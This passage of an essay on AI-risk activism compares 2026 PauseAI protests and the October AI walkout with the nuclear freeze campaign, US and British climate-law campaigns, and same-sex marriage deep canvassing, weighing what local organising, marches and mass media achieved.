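| London, February 2026 | About 300 at its peak; 500 over the whole day, according to the organisers | Transformer |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | About 200 | Decrypt |
| Dreamforce conference, San Francisco, September 2026 | About two dozen | KTVU |
| US walkout, 20 October 2026 | More than 50 cities, no total | UA.News |
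| San Francisco, 14 November 2026 | About 150 | Agence France-Presse |
| London, 21 November 2026 | Hundreds | A News |

These figures are mostly reporters' estimates, and nobody seems to have counted systematically. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. AI protests have clearly spread to more places, but the largest single marches do not seem to have grown much since February. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told Transformer at the February march that it would look tiny compared with what came next. PauseAI UK's next big march, after nine months of alarming news, still drew hundreds of people.

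Small protests can also prepare volunteers to respond when news breaks. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold because she thinks AI could kill everyone within two years. She volunteers for PauseAI, and after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic she helped to organise an emergency protest calling on the British government to act. A group needs people like her in place beforehand, because it can't train them in the week when reporters want to cover a protest.

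No one seems to have published an experiment on how AI protests affect people's attitudes. The October walkout could provide some evidence, since it happened in many cities on a date set in advance, as the Tea Party rallies did. Researchers could compare the cities where it rained with those where it stayed dry. But the walkout took place in about 50 cities, compared with more than 500 counties for the Tea Party rallies, so they would probably detect only a very large effect. It would be more practical to show survey panels real news reports of different AI protests, then ask viewers what the protesters wanted and whether they agreed with them.

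### What does a crowd want?

The walkout shows how a movement can grow by becoming less specific. The American group Irreplaceable organised it, and its page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 18 partners, including Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and National Nurses United, a large union. Stop the AI Race is on the list, but neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is. The page quotes people at AI companies who fear that AI could kill everyone, then describes what else readers stand to lose, including their careers and privacy. It presents the 1982 nuclear freeze rally as a model.

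All the partners could agree to the word "freeze". According to WTXL, the national demand was to pause new AI development until the public had more say in how the technology was used, a share of the profits and stronger safety protections. What people at each site wanted varied a good deal more:

- At Florida A&M University, students were mainly worried about AI surveillance. One also complained about companies that let AI reject job applicants.
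- In Denver the rally met outside the commission that regulates utilities. Its organiser told Denver7 that he wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres.
- In Boston, Boston 25 News (2026) quoted an organiser who wanted a freeze until there were stronger safety measures and public oversight. The head of the state teachers' union demanded "educators, not ed-tech".

A politician in Colorado could meet much of the Denver demand by stopping new data centres in the state. That would please the residents, but a company could build in Texas and train the same model there. A Massachusetts politician could keep chatbots out of primary schools. Both could then say they had listened to the movement without delaying superintelligence.

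But the partners also have what AI-risk groups badly need. A nurses' union already has members, local leaders and experience of getting people to take risks together, which PauseAI would need years to build. A demand can also be more convincing when people with different motives make it. Maxime Fournes argued this to the London crowd in February, saying that people worried about safety, jobs, art and democracy had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

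His argument holds only if they really had. One musician at that march told Transformer he would prefer a licensing scheme that allowed only legitimate uses of AI. Many marchers brought up data centres and water, and a group coordinating data-centre protests the same weekend supported the event. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug thinks that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction can both be right and should work together. They can, but they still have to agree on what to ask for, and the citizens' assembly her own group demands might decide against a pause.

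PauseAI's leaders don't want it to become a general anti-AI group, and its London march in November fit that aim better than the one in February. On their placards, marchers called AI an extinction threat and told companies not to build human-level AI. The three marchers Yeni Şafak quoted all talked about extinction or loss of control, and one distinguished this from his concern about cyber security. A minister watching would have had little doubt about what they wanted. The narrower message doesn't seem to have reduced turnout much from February's level, although a broad march after such an alarming summer might have been far bigger.

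The walkout's partners also lean clearly left, which makes the party split that Holly Elmore feared in 2023 more likely. A Republican senator who privately fears superintelligence will find it harder to speak out if voters associate the issue with Women's March and Schools Drop ICE. A binding limit that depended on one party's support would also be at risk whenever that party lost an election.

The broad alliance's protest and the narrow march should probably be separate events run by separate groups, which is roughly what happened in the autumn. PauseAI could send speakers and recruiters to a walkout without endorsing every demand. This arrangement would fail if the walkout's most prominent demand was one that governments could easily grant, because politicians might then think they had dealt with AI.

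### Should AI safety have anything to do with activism?

Some people who take AI risk seriously would prefer that there were no marches. In an online discussion about PauseAI, one critic argued that the public is losing patience with protesters. The critic said many groups copy the look of the civil rights movement without understanding what made it work. As people learn to ignore protests, in the critic's view, protesters turn to increasingly irritating tactics, and a growing share of the public sees any activist as harmful. AI safety would then lose the respectability that researchers spent years building. When asked for evidence, the critic admitted to relying on general impressions.

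A PauseAI protester in Britain replied that the country has a large march or demonstration most weeks, and that people mostly judge a protest by whether they agree with its cause. Those who disliked PauseAI's protests tended to find them naive or have technical objections, but did not think the protesters were wicked. The protester said PauseAI deliberately copies the look of groups such as Extinction Rebellion so that passers-by can see at once what is going on. More importantly, many people close to power already worry about AI but would suffer socially for saying so, and each news report about a protest makes the subject a little more normal to discuss.

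The reply is better supported than the criticism, at least for peaceful protest. Feinberg and colleagues found that extreme tactics draw less support than moderate ones, which is a reason to avoid blockades but not marches. The critic's fear about escalation is harder to dismiss. A group whose march of 300 gets no attention will be tempted to try something more dramatic, and PauseAI's rules don't bind Stop AI or a member of the public acting alone.

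The protester also said that politicians sometimes ask lobbyists where the protests are if AI is so important, but that the lack of protests might not be their real reason for doing nothing. ControlAI could test this by inviting the next politician who raises the question to speak at a protest.

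## What did the nuclear freeze campaign gain from films, ballots and marches?

The rally that the October walkout's organisers took as their model was held in New York on 12 June 1982. Estimates of its size range from several hundred thousand people to nearly a million. The rally was the high point of the nuclear freeze campaign, whose supporters feared that a technology could kill everyone and wanted rival powers to agree to stop building it. The campaign built an enormous movement but never got that agreement. AI-risk groups can learn a good deal from it because it used local organising, marches and mass media.

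### One demand, hundreds of local votes

In 1979 several American peace groups were already asking their government to stop making nuclear weapons. In a speech that December, Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them to ask the Soviet Union to stop as well. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, quotes her prediction that the great majority of Americans would then agree with them. Opponents could dismiss a one-sided halt by asking what Moscow would do, and a halt by both countries answered that objection. She had also wanted the groups to oppose military intervention abroad, but she dropped this before the speech, leaving only the demand that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *Framing Matters* (Common Dreams, 2012) points out that this was far easier to understand than most arms negotiations.

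Forsberg and a colleague wrote a plan for 1980 to 1984, in which the campaign would win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then the general public, before entering elections. Some supporters didn't wait and put a freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980. This dismayed the movement's leaders, and local activists then had to hurry to win the vote.

| Date | Vote | Result for the freeze |
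|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | 62 towns in western Massachusetts | Won in 59 |
| March 1982 | 180 Vermont town meetings | Won in 159 |
| Autumn 1982 | 10 states | Won in 9 |
| Autumn 1982 | District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties | Won in all but 3 |
| May 1983 | US House of Representatives | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| 1983 | US Senate | Defeated |

The autumn 1982 ballots covered about a third of the American electorate. Volunteers did most of the work, taking the freeze resolution to organisations they already belonged to and then to town meetings and councils. By mid-1982 the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts. Kristin Goss complained that gun-control leaders gave their volunteers too little to do, but a freeze volunteer could win a vote in her own town in a single evening and then try the county.

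None of these votes was binding. David Meyer notes in *How to Save the World* that state and local officials have no say over nuclear weapons, and the House resolution was only advisory. Later in May 1983 the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped, and some members voted for both the resolution and the money.

The local votes were useful mainly as evidence of what voters in a congressman's own district thought, which national polls couldn't show. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found that about 72% of Americans supported a freeze, but that support was less solid than it looked. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, reports that as many as eight in ten people backed a freeze in 1982, and about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. A Gallup poll described in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear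 Weapons Issues* (1983) found that most evangelicals approved of President Reagan's arms policies but would accept a freeze under the right conditions. A president who kept building weapons while promising to negotiate could satisfy voters like these.

### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby Lawrence, Kansas. Estimates of its audience range from just over 80 million to 100 million, at least a third of the country. David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, told GBH in *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) that fiction could reach far more people than news programmes about the arms race.

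Freeze groups did not pay for the film, but they spent months preparing for its broadcast. They got hold of advance copies, sent out kits for viewing parties and insisted that advertisements carry the phone numbers of local organisers as well as a national one. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Around the time it aired, members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes. In Lawrence, over 500 people attended a candlelight vigil.

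The government also prepared for the film. ABC followed it with a discussion programme that opened with George Shultz, the secretary of state. He agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said that America kept its weapons to prevent it. Viewers who kept watching heard the government's interpretation before a freeze volunteer could offer a different one.

Two groups of researchers surveyed people before and after the film. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast and found that the film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or defence. They also examined how many people had contacted the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a surge in activism. The one surprising change was an increase in support for Reagan.

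*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. By the second survey, nuclear war had become more salient and people were more likely to say they would do something about it, especially if they had watched. But they also had less confidence that anything they did would help, and less desire to survive a nuclear war.

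These results are compatible, because the first study looked mostly for changes of opinion and the second for changes in attention and intention. So many Americans already favoured a freeze that the film had few people left to convert. The second study is more encouraging for organisers, because a local group should be able to recruit people who are frightened, willing to act and unsure that it would help. The group can give them something to do and company while they do it. But intending to act is easier than acting, and Crossen and colleagues found little action when they looked for it. Physicians for Social Responsibility claimed that more people now wanted to get involved but, as Overpeck notes, cited no research. A count of how many guests at viewing parties were still attending meetings six months later would have been more useful than either survey.

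The rise in concern may also have had other causes. Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak measured appeared in people who hadn't watched the film, and they attributed these to the publicity around it. The week the film aired, West Germany's parliament approved the arrival of new American missiles, and the Soviet Union walked out of talks about them. The film also didn't start a longer rise in fear. In a master's thesis comparing survey data with the publicity, Powell found that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling.

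### Why did the movement fade?

In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their presidential platform, but Reagan won 49 states. The campaign shrank over the next few years and merged with an older peace group in 1987.

Meyer argues that people stop mobilising when political institutions seem able to manage the problem, even if they haven't solved it. A political response therefore makes a movement harder to sustain. He rejects the idea that the freeze's supporters simply got tired. By 1984 Reagan had softened his language, the House had passed a freeze resolution and a major party had adopted the cause, so a worried citizen could reasonably think that politicians were dealing with the problem. Meanwhile, the military budget was rising and American missiles were arriving in Europe.

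His theory fits most of the facts, but it doesn't easily explain why the movement began to shrink when there were no negotiations to reassure anyone. The arms talks had collapsed in November 1983 and didn't resume until 1985. Loss of publicity may explain some of the decline. Wittner says that a rapid fall in news coverage after 1983 weakened the campaign's momentum, as did the Senate's vote and Reagan's re-election. But the fall in coverage may have been as much a result of the decline as a cause of it.

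A drop in coverage can also make a movement look less active than it is. One interviewee told GBH that the freeze had no national news coverage in 1980 and 1981 either, when it was spreading quickly from town to town, and that similar local work continued after the big marches stopped. The merged organisation, Peace Action, still exists. Local groups evidently outlasted the attention, but they couldn't keep the freeze in national politics.

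The campaign also suffered from the party split that Holly Elmore feared for AI. The Senate resolution was bipartisan when Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced it in March 1982. But after one party put the freeze in its platform, that party's defeat looked like a rejection of the freeze.

### Did it change Reagan's policy?

Wittner makes the strongest claim for the movement. He notes that in April 1982, shortly after the Senate resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. From 1985 Reagan had a willing partner in Mikhail Gorbachev, who met Western peace campaigners often and said he had absorbed their ideas. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing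 and were cutting their arsenals.

Reagan's officials certainly took the campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, organised a group of agencies to fight it and told Wittner years afterwards that they had seen it as a threat to Reagan's re-election. His admission is good evidence because officials usually prefer to claim that protesters made no difference. But it shows only that they wanted to defeat the freeze, and they could have softened their language to help do that.

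Knopf (2018), though once a freeze activist himself, makes a narrower claim in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*. Reagan had wanted to finish a huge round of new weapons before negotiating. Knopf concludes that pressure from the movement made Reagan prepare proposals and begin negotiating sooner. Once serious talks started, protesters had little influence over the details.

Europe is a partial exception. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles there if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. That evening an American official told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from protesters' banners, according to History News Network. The administration adopted it partly to weaken the protests, and many people expected the Soviets to refuse. Gorbachev eventually accepted, and a 1987 treaty abolished the missiles. Politicians who adopt a demand insincerely can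 end up having to honour it if it is specific enough, and the slogan "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20" named the missiles.

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". In an article also called *The Day After* (2023), Craig argues that the film and other events that autumn led to a sharp reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. But Reagan had already been saying for 18 months that nuclear war was unwinnable. In the same diary entry, quoted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, he wrote that the country must do all it can to have a deterrent. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and the missiles went to Europe on schedule. The film may have strengthened feelings he already had, but if so, it did this by reaching one viewer, which is closer to direct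 briefing than to mass persuasion.

### Which method deserves the credit?

The dates suggest that the freeze campaign's gains came mainly from local organising. Reagan proposed talks on long-range missiles in May 1982, a month before the New York rally, six months before most of the state ballots and a year and a half before *The Day After*. If American campaigners hastened those talks, they did so through early local work, including the Vermont town meetings and the Senate resolution, with help from the large European marches of 1981. The ballots then probably made the House vote possible.

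Publicity was also part of that local work. Activists handed out a great deal of literature, and groups across the country showed a short film by Physicians for Social Responsibility at their meetings. These screenings were more like the NRA's magazine than a television advertisement, since a volunteer was in the room to ask viewers to help. *The Day After* can be credited only with a few weeks of intense attention and an increase in the number of people who said they meant to act.

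Other gains had little to do with either method. The movement owed much of its growth to Reagan. *The SDI*, a study of how his later plan for missile defence affected the movement, describes fear of war spreading in 1981 as he built up weapons and said that a limited nuclear war was possible. One of his defence officials claimed that Americans could survive by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth. Gorbachev's rise to power was also outside the campaigners' control, and without him talks might have gone on for years without producing deep cuts.

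### How AI differs

Two governments owned nearly all the nuclear weapons. If their leaders agreed to a freeze, they could order their own factories and armed forces to carry it out. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so a government would first have to pass laws to regulate an industry that spends heavily on elections. A treaty might also have to cover countries that have no leading AI company now but could host one later.

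The freeze campaign also didn't have to explain the danger. Americans had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and in a late 1981 poll three-quarters of them expected a nuclear war within a few years. Only about a third of Americans see a high risk of extinction from AI. Forsberg's volunteers started with a public that already believed them, so their success shows what organising can do after most of the persuasion is over. It is weaker evidence that AI-risk groups can recruit as quickly before more people accept their argument.

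Forsberg could also argue that a halt would leave the two sides roughly equal, although Reagan disputed this. But American companies currently have the strongest AI models, so a pause now would leave China behind. Campaigners who want China to sign a pause agreement would have to say what it would get in return.

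## What did climate campaigners get from advertising and from local groups?

Between 2005 and 2010, environmental groups in the United States and Britain campaigned for national laws to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The Americans put most of their new money into advertising and bargaining with companies, and the Senate never passed their bill. The British campaign relied on local groups that got people to write to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act 2008 with only three votes against. However, the British campaigners had much easier politics, and the American failure has several other possible explanations, so this comparison doesn't show that local groups work better than advertising.

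### What viewers of *An Inconvenient Truth* did

The American advertising grew out of a film. *An Inconvenient Truth*, released in 2006, showed former vice president Al Gore lecturing on climate change. In a 2011 paper, the economist Grant Jacobsen measured its effect on sales of carbon offsets, which people buy voluntarily to pay for emission cuts elsewhere. He compared areas within ten miles of a cinema that showed the film with areas farther away. In the two months after the film's release, offset purchases rose by about 50% in the nearby areas relative to the others. He found little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

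The two sets of areas had similar buying patterns at other times, so the film probably caused the rise. But few Americans bought offsets, and a private purchase puts no pressure on politicians. The psychologist Jessica Nolan reported in 2010 that after seeing the film, people knew more, cared more and were more willing to cut their emissions. A month later, that willingness had not necessarily turned into action. Surveys after *The Day After* found the same gap between what people intended to do and what they did.

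The film may have had more influence on politics than on its viewers' habits. Carter and Childs's *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* lists it among the events that made climate change a pressing issue in Britain in 2006. If so, the British campaign benefited from an American film because campaigners already had a bill and people ready to lobby for it.

### $300 million for advertising

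Gore funded a new organisation, the Alliance for Climate Protection, with the proceeds of the film, other income and money from private donors. In spring 2008 the Alliance announced a three-year, $300 million advertising campaign to recruit 10 million advocates for new climate laws. It had raised about half the money by then, according to The New York Times' *Gore Group Plans Ad Blitz on Global Warming* (2008). Gore said he had tried everything else he knew, and that the way to solve the crisis was to "change the way the public thinks about it", as quoted in Mongabay's *Gore to spend $300 million on global warming ads* (2008).

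The Alliance wanted to reach people who didn't follow the news, so it bought advertising time during programmes such as *American Idol*. It also tried to avoid dividing people by party. CBS News' *Gore Launches $300 Million Campaign* describes an advert in which Pat Robertson, a conservative preacher, and Al Sharpton, a liberal one, agreed that they had to save the planet.

It is unclear how much of the planned $300 million the Alliance spent on adverts. *Naming the Problem* (2013), by the political scientist Theda Skocpol, puts the Alliance's funding at about $80 million to $100 million a year, which is close to the plan. But that figure covers the whole organisation, which also claimed to have field organisers in more than two dozen states.

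Public concern about climate change fell while the adverts ran. It might have fallen further without them, but the Alliance had hoped for a large rise. Luers (2013) notes that after more than ten years of efforts to engage the public, the vast majority of Americans still gave the issue a low priority.

### The bargain in Washington

The main American groups wanted a law that would have created a cap-and-trade system. Under cap and trade, the government sets a limit on total emissions, lowers it over time and issues permits that add up to the limit. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't. A similar system had reduced acid rain in the 1990s at a lower cost than expected, and the approach appealed to some Republicans and business leaders.

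Five large environmental organisations and more than two dozen company heads formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to design the bill. They hoped the companies would bring Republican votes. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. One compromise after another collapsed, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader abandoned the bill without a vote.

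Skocpol thinks the bargaining favoured the companies from the start. A company could help write the bill through USCAP while its trade association lobbied against it. The environmental groups relied entirely on reaching a deal, so they kept making concessions. An AI-safety group that negotiated a bill with AI companies could easily end up in the same position.

### What did Skocpol think was missing?

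Her main argument is that nobody outside Washington was pushing for the bill. Insiders worked out its details, while pollsters and advertising writers tried to build general public support. The adverts promised "green jobs" without explaining what the bill would do for a particular family. Opponents said it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year in higher energy bills. In May 2009 only 24% of Americans told a pollster they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

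Skocpol compares this with health reform, which the same Congress passed in March 2010. In 2008 Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups, began building a network across the country. It spent $47 million over two years, about half of what the Alliance received in one year. Each member of its steering committee had to contribute two staff and at least $500,000 in resources, and lead groups in each state signed contracts to hold events.

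In January 2010 the Democrats lost the Senate seat that had given them 60 votes, and health reform nearly failed. The coalition dropped its favourite provision, a government insurance plan, and pressed Democrats in their own districts to pass what was left. When the climate bill was in similar trouble that spring, there was no comparable network to save it.

In the summer of 2009, supporters of the climate campaign set up Clean Energy Works, which had about 200 field organisers and also spent about $50 million on adverts. But the group started after the House had voted, more than a year after the health coalition received its first money. Skocpol says its organisers mostly staged events for the media. A campaign can therefore hire organisers without doing much organising, which may take longer than a bill spends in the Senate.

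Her evidence that the health coalition made the difference is weaker than her evidence about what climate campaigners lacked. When she and a colleague interviewed people involved in the health bill, those in the Senate dismissed the coalition's efforts. She thinks they probably owed it more than they realised. That may be true, since insiders tend to credit other insiders, but it is her judgement. The Scholars Strategy Network's *The Politics of America's Fight against Global Warming* notes that the Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned her report. The fund's director had already publicly criticised the climate campaign's strategy.

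### Recession, Senate rules and opponents

Some of the bill's supporters blamed the recession. Nisbet (2011) points out in *Climate Shift* that concern about climate change peaked in 2006 and 2007, when unemployment was at its lowest for a decade, and fell as people lost their jobs. Skocpol answers that the recession didn't stop the House from passing the climate bill or Congress from passing health reform. That doesn't rule out the recession as a cause, because it could have made both bills less popular and defeated only the one with fewer votes to spare.

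Others blamed President Obama for putting health care first, though he helped find the last House votes for the climate bill. When campaigners wanted more, his chief of staff told them to "get me some Republicans".

That demand points to a harder problem for Skocpol's comparison. Health reform had been a Democratic goal for decades and could pass with Democratic votes alone. The climate bill needed Republican senators, because Democrats from coal and oil states were never going to support cap and trade, and 44 House Democrats voted against it. After January 2010, Democrats could also finish health reform with a simple majority because the Senate had already passed its own version, an option they didn't have for the climate bill. A national network could have encouraged nervous Democrats, but it is much less clear that such a network could have persuaded a Republican who feared his own party's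 voters.

Republican senators had good reason to fear the Tea Party, which grew to about 900 local groups. Its members shouted down Democrats at public meetings in the summer of 2009. In 2010 they helped defeat Republicans who looked willing to compromise, including Mike Castle, who had voted for cap and trade and lost his party's nomination for a Senate seat. Wealthy conservative groups paid for advertising and supported the challengers.

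Skocpol treats this as the main reason the Republican votes disappeared. It partly supports her thesis, since the opposition had what she says the climate campaign lacked, though it is sometimes offered as an alternative to that thesis.

The campaigners' opponents also had mass media. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) notes that attacks on climate science on Fox News coincided with a shift in Republican voters' views. Nisbet is more cautious about whether Fox caused the shift, because people who already doubted the science were more likely to watch it. If the broadcasts did change minds, they had advantages over Gore's adverts. Conservative hosts spoke every day to people who trusted them, and many viewers could then join a local group.

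Lack of money alone doesn't explain the defeat. Nisbet calls the campaign possibly the best-financed political cause in American history. Skocpol thinks he overstated its resources compared with its opponents', but agrees that it wasn't short of money. Nisbet also cites a study of nearly 100 policy issues by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, in which the poorer side was no more likely to lose. That is somewhat encouraging for AI-risk groups, which will always have less money than the AI companies.

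### The Big Ask

In late 2004 Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, two campaigners at the British branch of Friends of the Earth, came up with the idea for a law that would commit every British government to steady cuts in emissions. Worthington had noticed that emissions were no longer falling, although the government kept publishing plans to cut them. Williams wrote a two-page draft, which three MPs from different parties introduced in April 2005.

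The organisation launched its campaign, the Big Ask, in May with Radiohead's singer, Thom Yorke. It asked people to send their MP a postcard calling for the law. MPs could show support by signing an early day motion, a kind of petition within Parliament. Mike Childs, who helped run the campaign, and Neil Carter recall in their later study of it that about 200 postcards seemed to be enough to get an MP's signature. Local groups spread their work across constituencies so that as many MPs as possible would receive that number.

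| Date | People who had asked their MP | MPs who had signed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | No figure | Over 200 |
| May 2006 | 100,000 | About 300 |
| September 2006 | No figure | 380 |
| November 2006 | 130,000 | 412 |

Two hundred people is about 0.3% of the voters in a British constituency, far below the 3.5% that activists often quote. But 200 is a campaigner's rule of thumb and, judging by the table, it probably doesn't apply to every MP. At the end of 2005, the campaign was aiming for only 40,000 supporters by the end of 2006. So the first 200 MPs presumably signed after far fewer than 200 postcards each, because they already agreed. The postcards probably mattered more for the later signatures.

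Signing a motion is easy for an MP, but the 412 who signed made up 64% of the House of Commons and a majority of every party in it, even though ministers by convention don't sign. In the autumn of 2006, constituents personally lobbied 620 of the 646 MPs. The government had at first rejected the idea of a climate bill, but it announced one that November.

The campaign then worked to strengthen the bill. The final Act required an 80% cut by 2050, up from 60% in the draft, though ministers refused binding targets for every year. According to Friends of the Earth Europe's *World's first climate law is a victory for people power* (2008), more than 200,000 people had emailed, written to or visited their MP by the time MPs voted 463 to 3 for the bill in October 2008.

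In Han's terms, the Big Ask was mostly mobilising, since sending a postcard teaches people very little. But it depended on earlier organising. Friends of the Earth had about 185 local groups whose members already knew how to lobby an MP, and it had practised the method on earlier, less successful bills. The campaign also used mass communication, including concerts, a cinema advert and celebrities, to find supporters and lead them directly to a request.

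### How lucky was the Big Ask?

David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and wanted to improve his party's image by making it greener. Gordon Brown, who hoped to succeed Tony Blair as prime minister, couldn't risk looking less green than Cameron. David Miliband, the new environment secretary, was a possible rival to Brown and wanted a success of his own. On 1 September 2006 Cameron publicly backed the bill beside the director of Friends of the Earth. Miliband said privately that Labour could not be the only party against it, and within six weeks he promised a law.

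Other conditions helped as well:

- The economy was growing, and the Stern report that October warned that climate change could do it great harm.
- Some energy companies wanted annual targets, because these would help them to plan investments.
- The bill imposed no immediate cost on anyone, and Friends of the Earth deliberately didn't say how the country should meet the targets. It even avoided rejecting nuclear power.
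- A British government with a majority can pass almost any bill it wants, so the campaign had to persuade only a few party leaders.

A campaign group can't arrange most of this. But Brown had told environmental groups in December 2005 to mobilise the public and make it politically easier for the government to act, and Saskia Bricmont made a similar request to PauseAI. Brown's case shows that a politician who asks for public support sometimes means it, at least when a rival is already offering the same policy.

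Friends of the Earth groups then tried the method in other European countries, where it mostly worked less well. Voters in many of these countries choose party lists, so an individual politician has less reason to care about 200 postcards from one district. In Hungary, more than 400 civil society groups backed a climate bill, but the government withdrew it just before the 2010 election under pressure from the fossil fuel lobby. The financial crisis had also made climate change a lower priority. Several countries later passed climate laws, but Carter and Childs don't credit the campaign for them.

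AI campaigners in Britain have the same constituencies and a draft bill. But a ban on superintelligence would cost some very rich companies a great deal as soon as it took effect, and it couldn't leave the difficult choices to later governments.

Friends of the Earth also struggled to keep its new supporters. The number of local groups rose from about 185 to 224 during the campaign, but staff in other departments wanted their resources back. The organisation moved on to rainforests and food and dropped the well-known slogan. The Act has outlasted the campaign's momentum, although in 2025 the Conservatives, who had helped bring it about, promised to repeal it.

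### 350.org and the Sunrise Movement

After 2010 many American climate campaigners gave up on bargaining and turned to local groups and direct action. The writer Bill McKibben and a group of students had founded 350.org in 2008. In 2011 it helped organise two weeks of sit-ins at the White House against Keystone XL, a planned pipeline for oil from Canada, and police arrested more than 1,200 people. Obama delayed his decision, then rejected the pipeline in 2015. Trump revived it, and Joe Biden cancelled it on his first day as president in 2021.

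The protesters deserve a good deal of credit for the delay, because officials had been expected to approve the pipeline until the protests made it a national issue. Nebraska landowners who feared for their water also fought the route. The campaign had picked a decision that a president could make alone, so it didn't need the Senate, but the next president could reverse the decision. Stopping one pipeline didn't limit national emissions, and companies could move oil in other ways.

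The Sunrise Movement, a network of young activists founded in 2017, went back to demanding national legislation. In November 2018, members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to lead the House, and called for a Green New Deal, a huge programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs. The idea quickly became famous and partisan. Abel Gustafson and colleagues found that Republican voters' support for it fell from 64% to 44% between December 2018 and April 2019, as more of them heard about it.

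Sunrise influenced the Democrats. In 2020 one of its founders sat on a panel that advised Biden's campaign on climate policy, and Biden soon proposed a much larger climate plan. Sunrise may also have made that plan look moderate, as Just Stop Oil may have made Friends of the Earth look moderate.

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with about $370 billion for climate and energy. It offered subsidies and set no cap on emissions, and no Republican voted for it. The Democratic leader in the Senate and Joe Manchin, a senator from coal-producing West Virginia, settled its final terms in private talks. Activists can fairly claim to have helped make climate a priority for Democrats, but they didn't decide what Manchin would accept. Skocpol had argued that a climate law needed a movement behind it and visible benefits for ordinary families. The 2022 law had some of both, but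 a Republican Congress still cut back many of its subsidies in 2025.

### From a pledge to an email

Greenpeace UK's Project Climate Vote, which began in 2023, shows how far numbers can fall between contacting people and getting them to act. Greenpeace trained 2,500 volunteers, who knocked on 50,000 doors and made 14,000 phone calls. It collected 223,737 pledges from voters and got 10,315 emails to candidates. These figures come from a comparison that favours ControlAI, in a post co-written by lgonza, a member of a group that works with ControlAI.

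That is about one email for every 22 pledges, and some people may have sent more than one. It is an average of only 16 emails for each of Britain's 650 constituencies, split among several candidates, whereas the Big Ask aimed for about 200 postcards to a single MP.

The doorstep work was smaller than the pledge total suggests. Even if every door knock and phone call had produced a pledge, they would account for fewer than a third of the total, so most pledges must have come by some other route, probably online. Trained volunteers knocked on an average of 20 doors each, roughly one evening's work, so either many of them never canvassed or they did other work that isn't in the figures.

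In the two British campaigns, filling in a Big Ask postcard was itself a political action, while signing Greenpeace's pledge was a promise to take one later, when voting. Emails are therefore an incomplete measure of what the pledge achieved. Greenpeace could have learned more from a randomised test of whether pledging changed how people voted.

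## Can volunteers do the persuading?

Greenpeace's volunteers went door to door to collect pledges, but American campaigners for same-sex marriage sent theirs to change people's minds, so persuasion and organising became the same work. Their method, deep canvassing, is a long doorstep conversation in which canvasser and voter exchange personal experiences without judgement. Campaign contact usually has close to no effect in experiments, but deep canvassing is one of the few kinds that has lasting effects.

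### After Proposition 8

In November 2008 Californians voted by 52% to 48% for Proposition 8, which ended same-sex marriage in the state, although polls had shown it losing. Third Way's *Marriage for Gay Couples* (2014), by a think tank that worked on the message of the campaigners for same-sex marriage, counts it as their 30th defeat in 30 statewide votes. MinnPost's *How love and commitment led to legal same-sex marriage in Minnesota* (2023) describes the kind of advert that kept beating them, in which a little girl comes home from school and tells her mother she has learned that she can marry a princess.

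The losing side had barely tried to persuade anyone in person. *Persuasion Through Values-Based Conversations*, by the national campaign group Freedom to Marry, recalls that canvassers' scripts had only a few talking points, one of which began "regardless of how you feel about gay people". Some leaders and funders thought that persuading voters one at a time was impossible or would take far too long. Three months after the defeat, activists in southern California went back to voters' doors and asked how they had voted and why. Working with a local gay and lesbian centre and a state group, they had 40,000 such conversations in the first year.

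In an Oregon poll, 74% of voters said that couples like themselves married for love and commitment. Only 37% said the same of gay couples, while 42% thought gay couples wanted rights and benefits. Campaigners had been talking about rights for years, and this had evidently shaped voters' views. They changed their message to say that gay couples wanted to marry for the same reasons as everyone else.

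Third Way also found that people who thought gay couples married for commitment were much more likely to support them. That doesn't prove the new message would change votes, because people who already like a group tend to credit it with better motives.

### Maine and Minnesota

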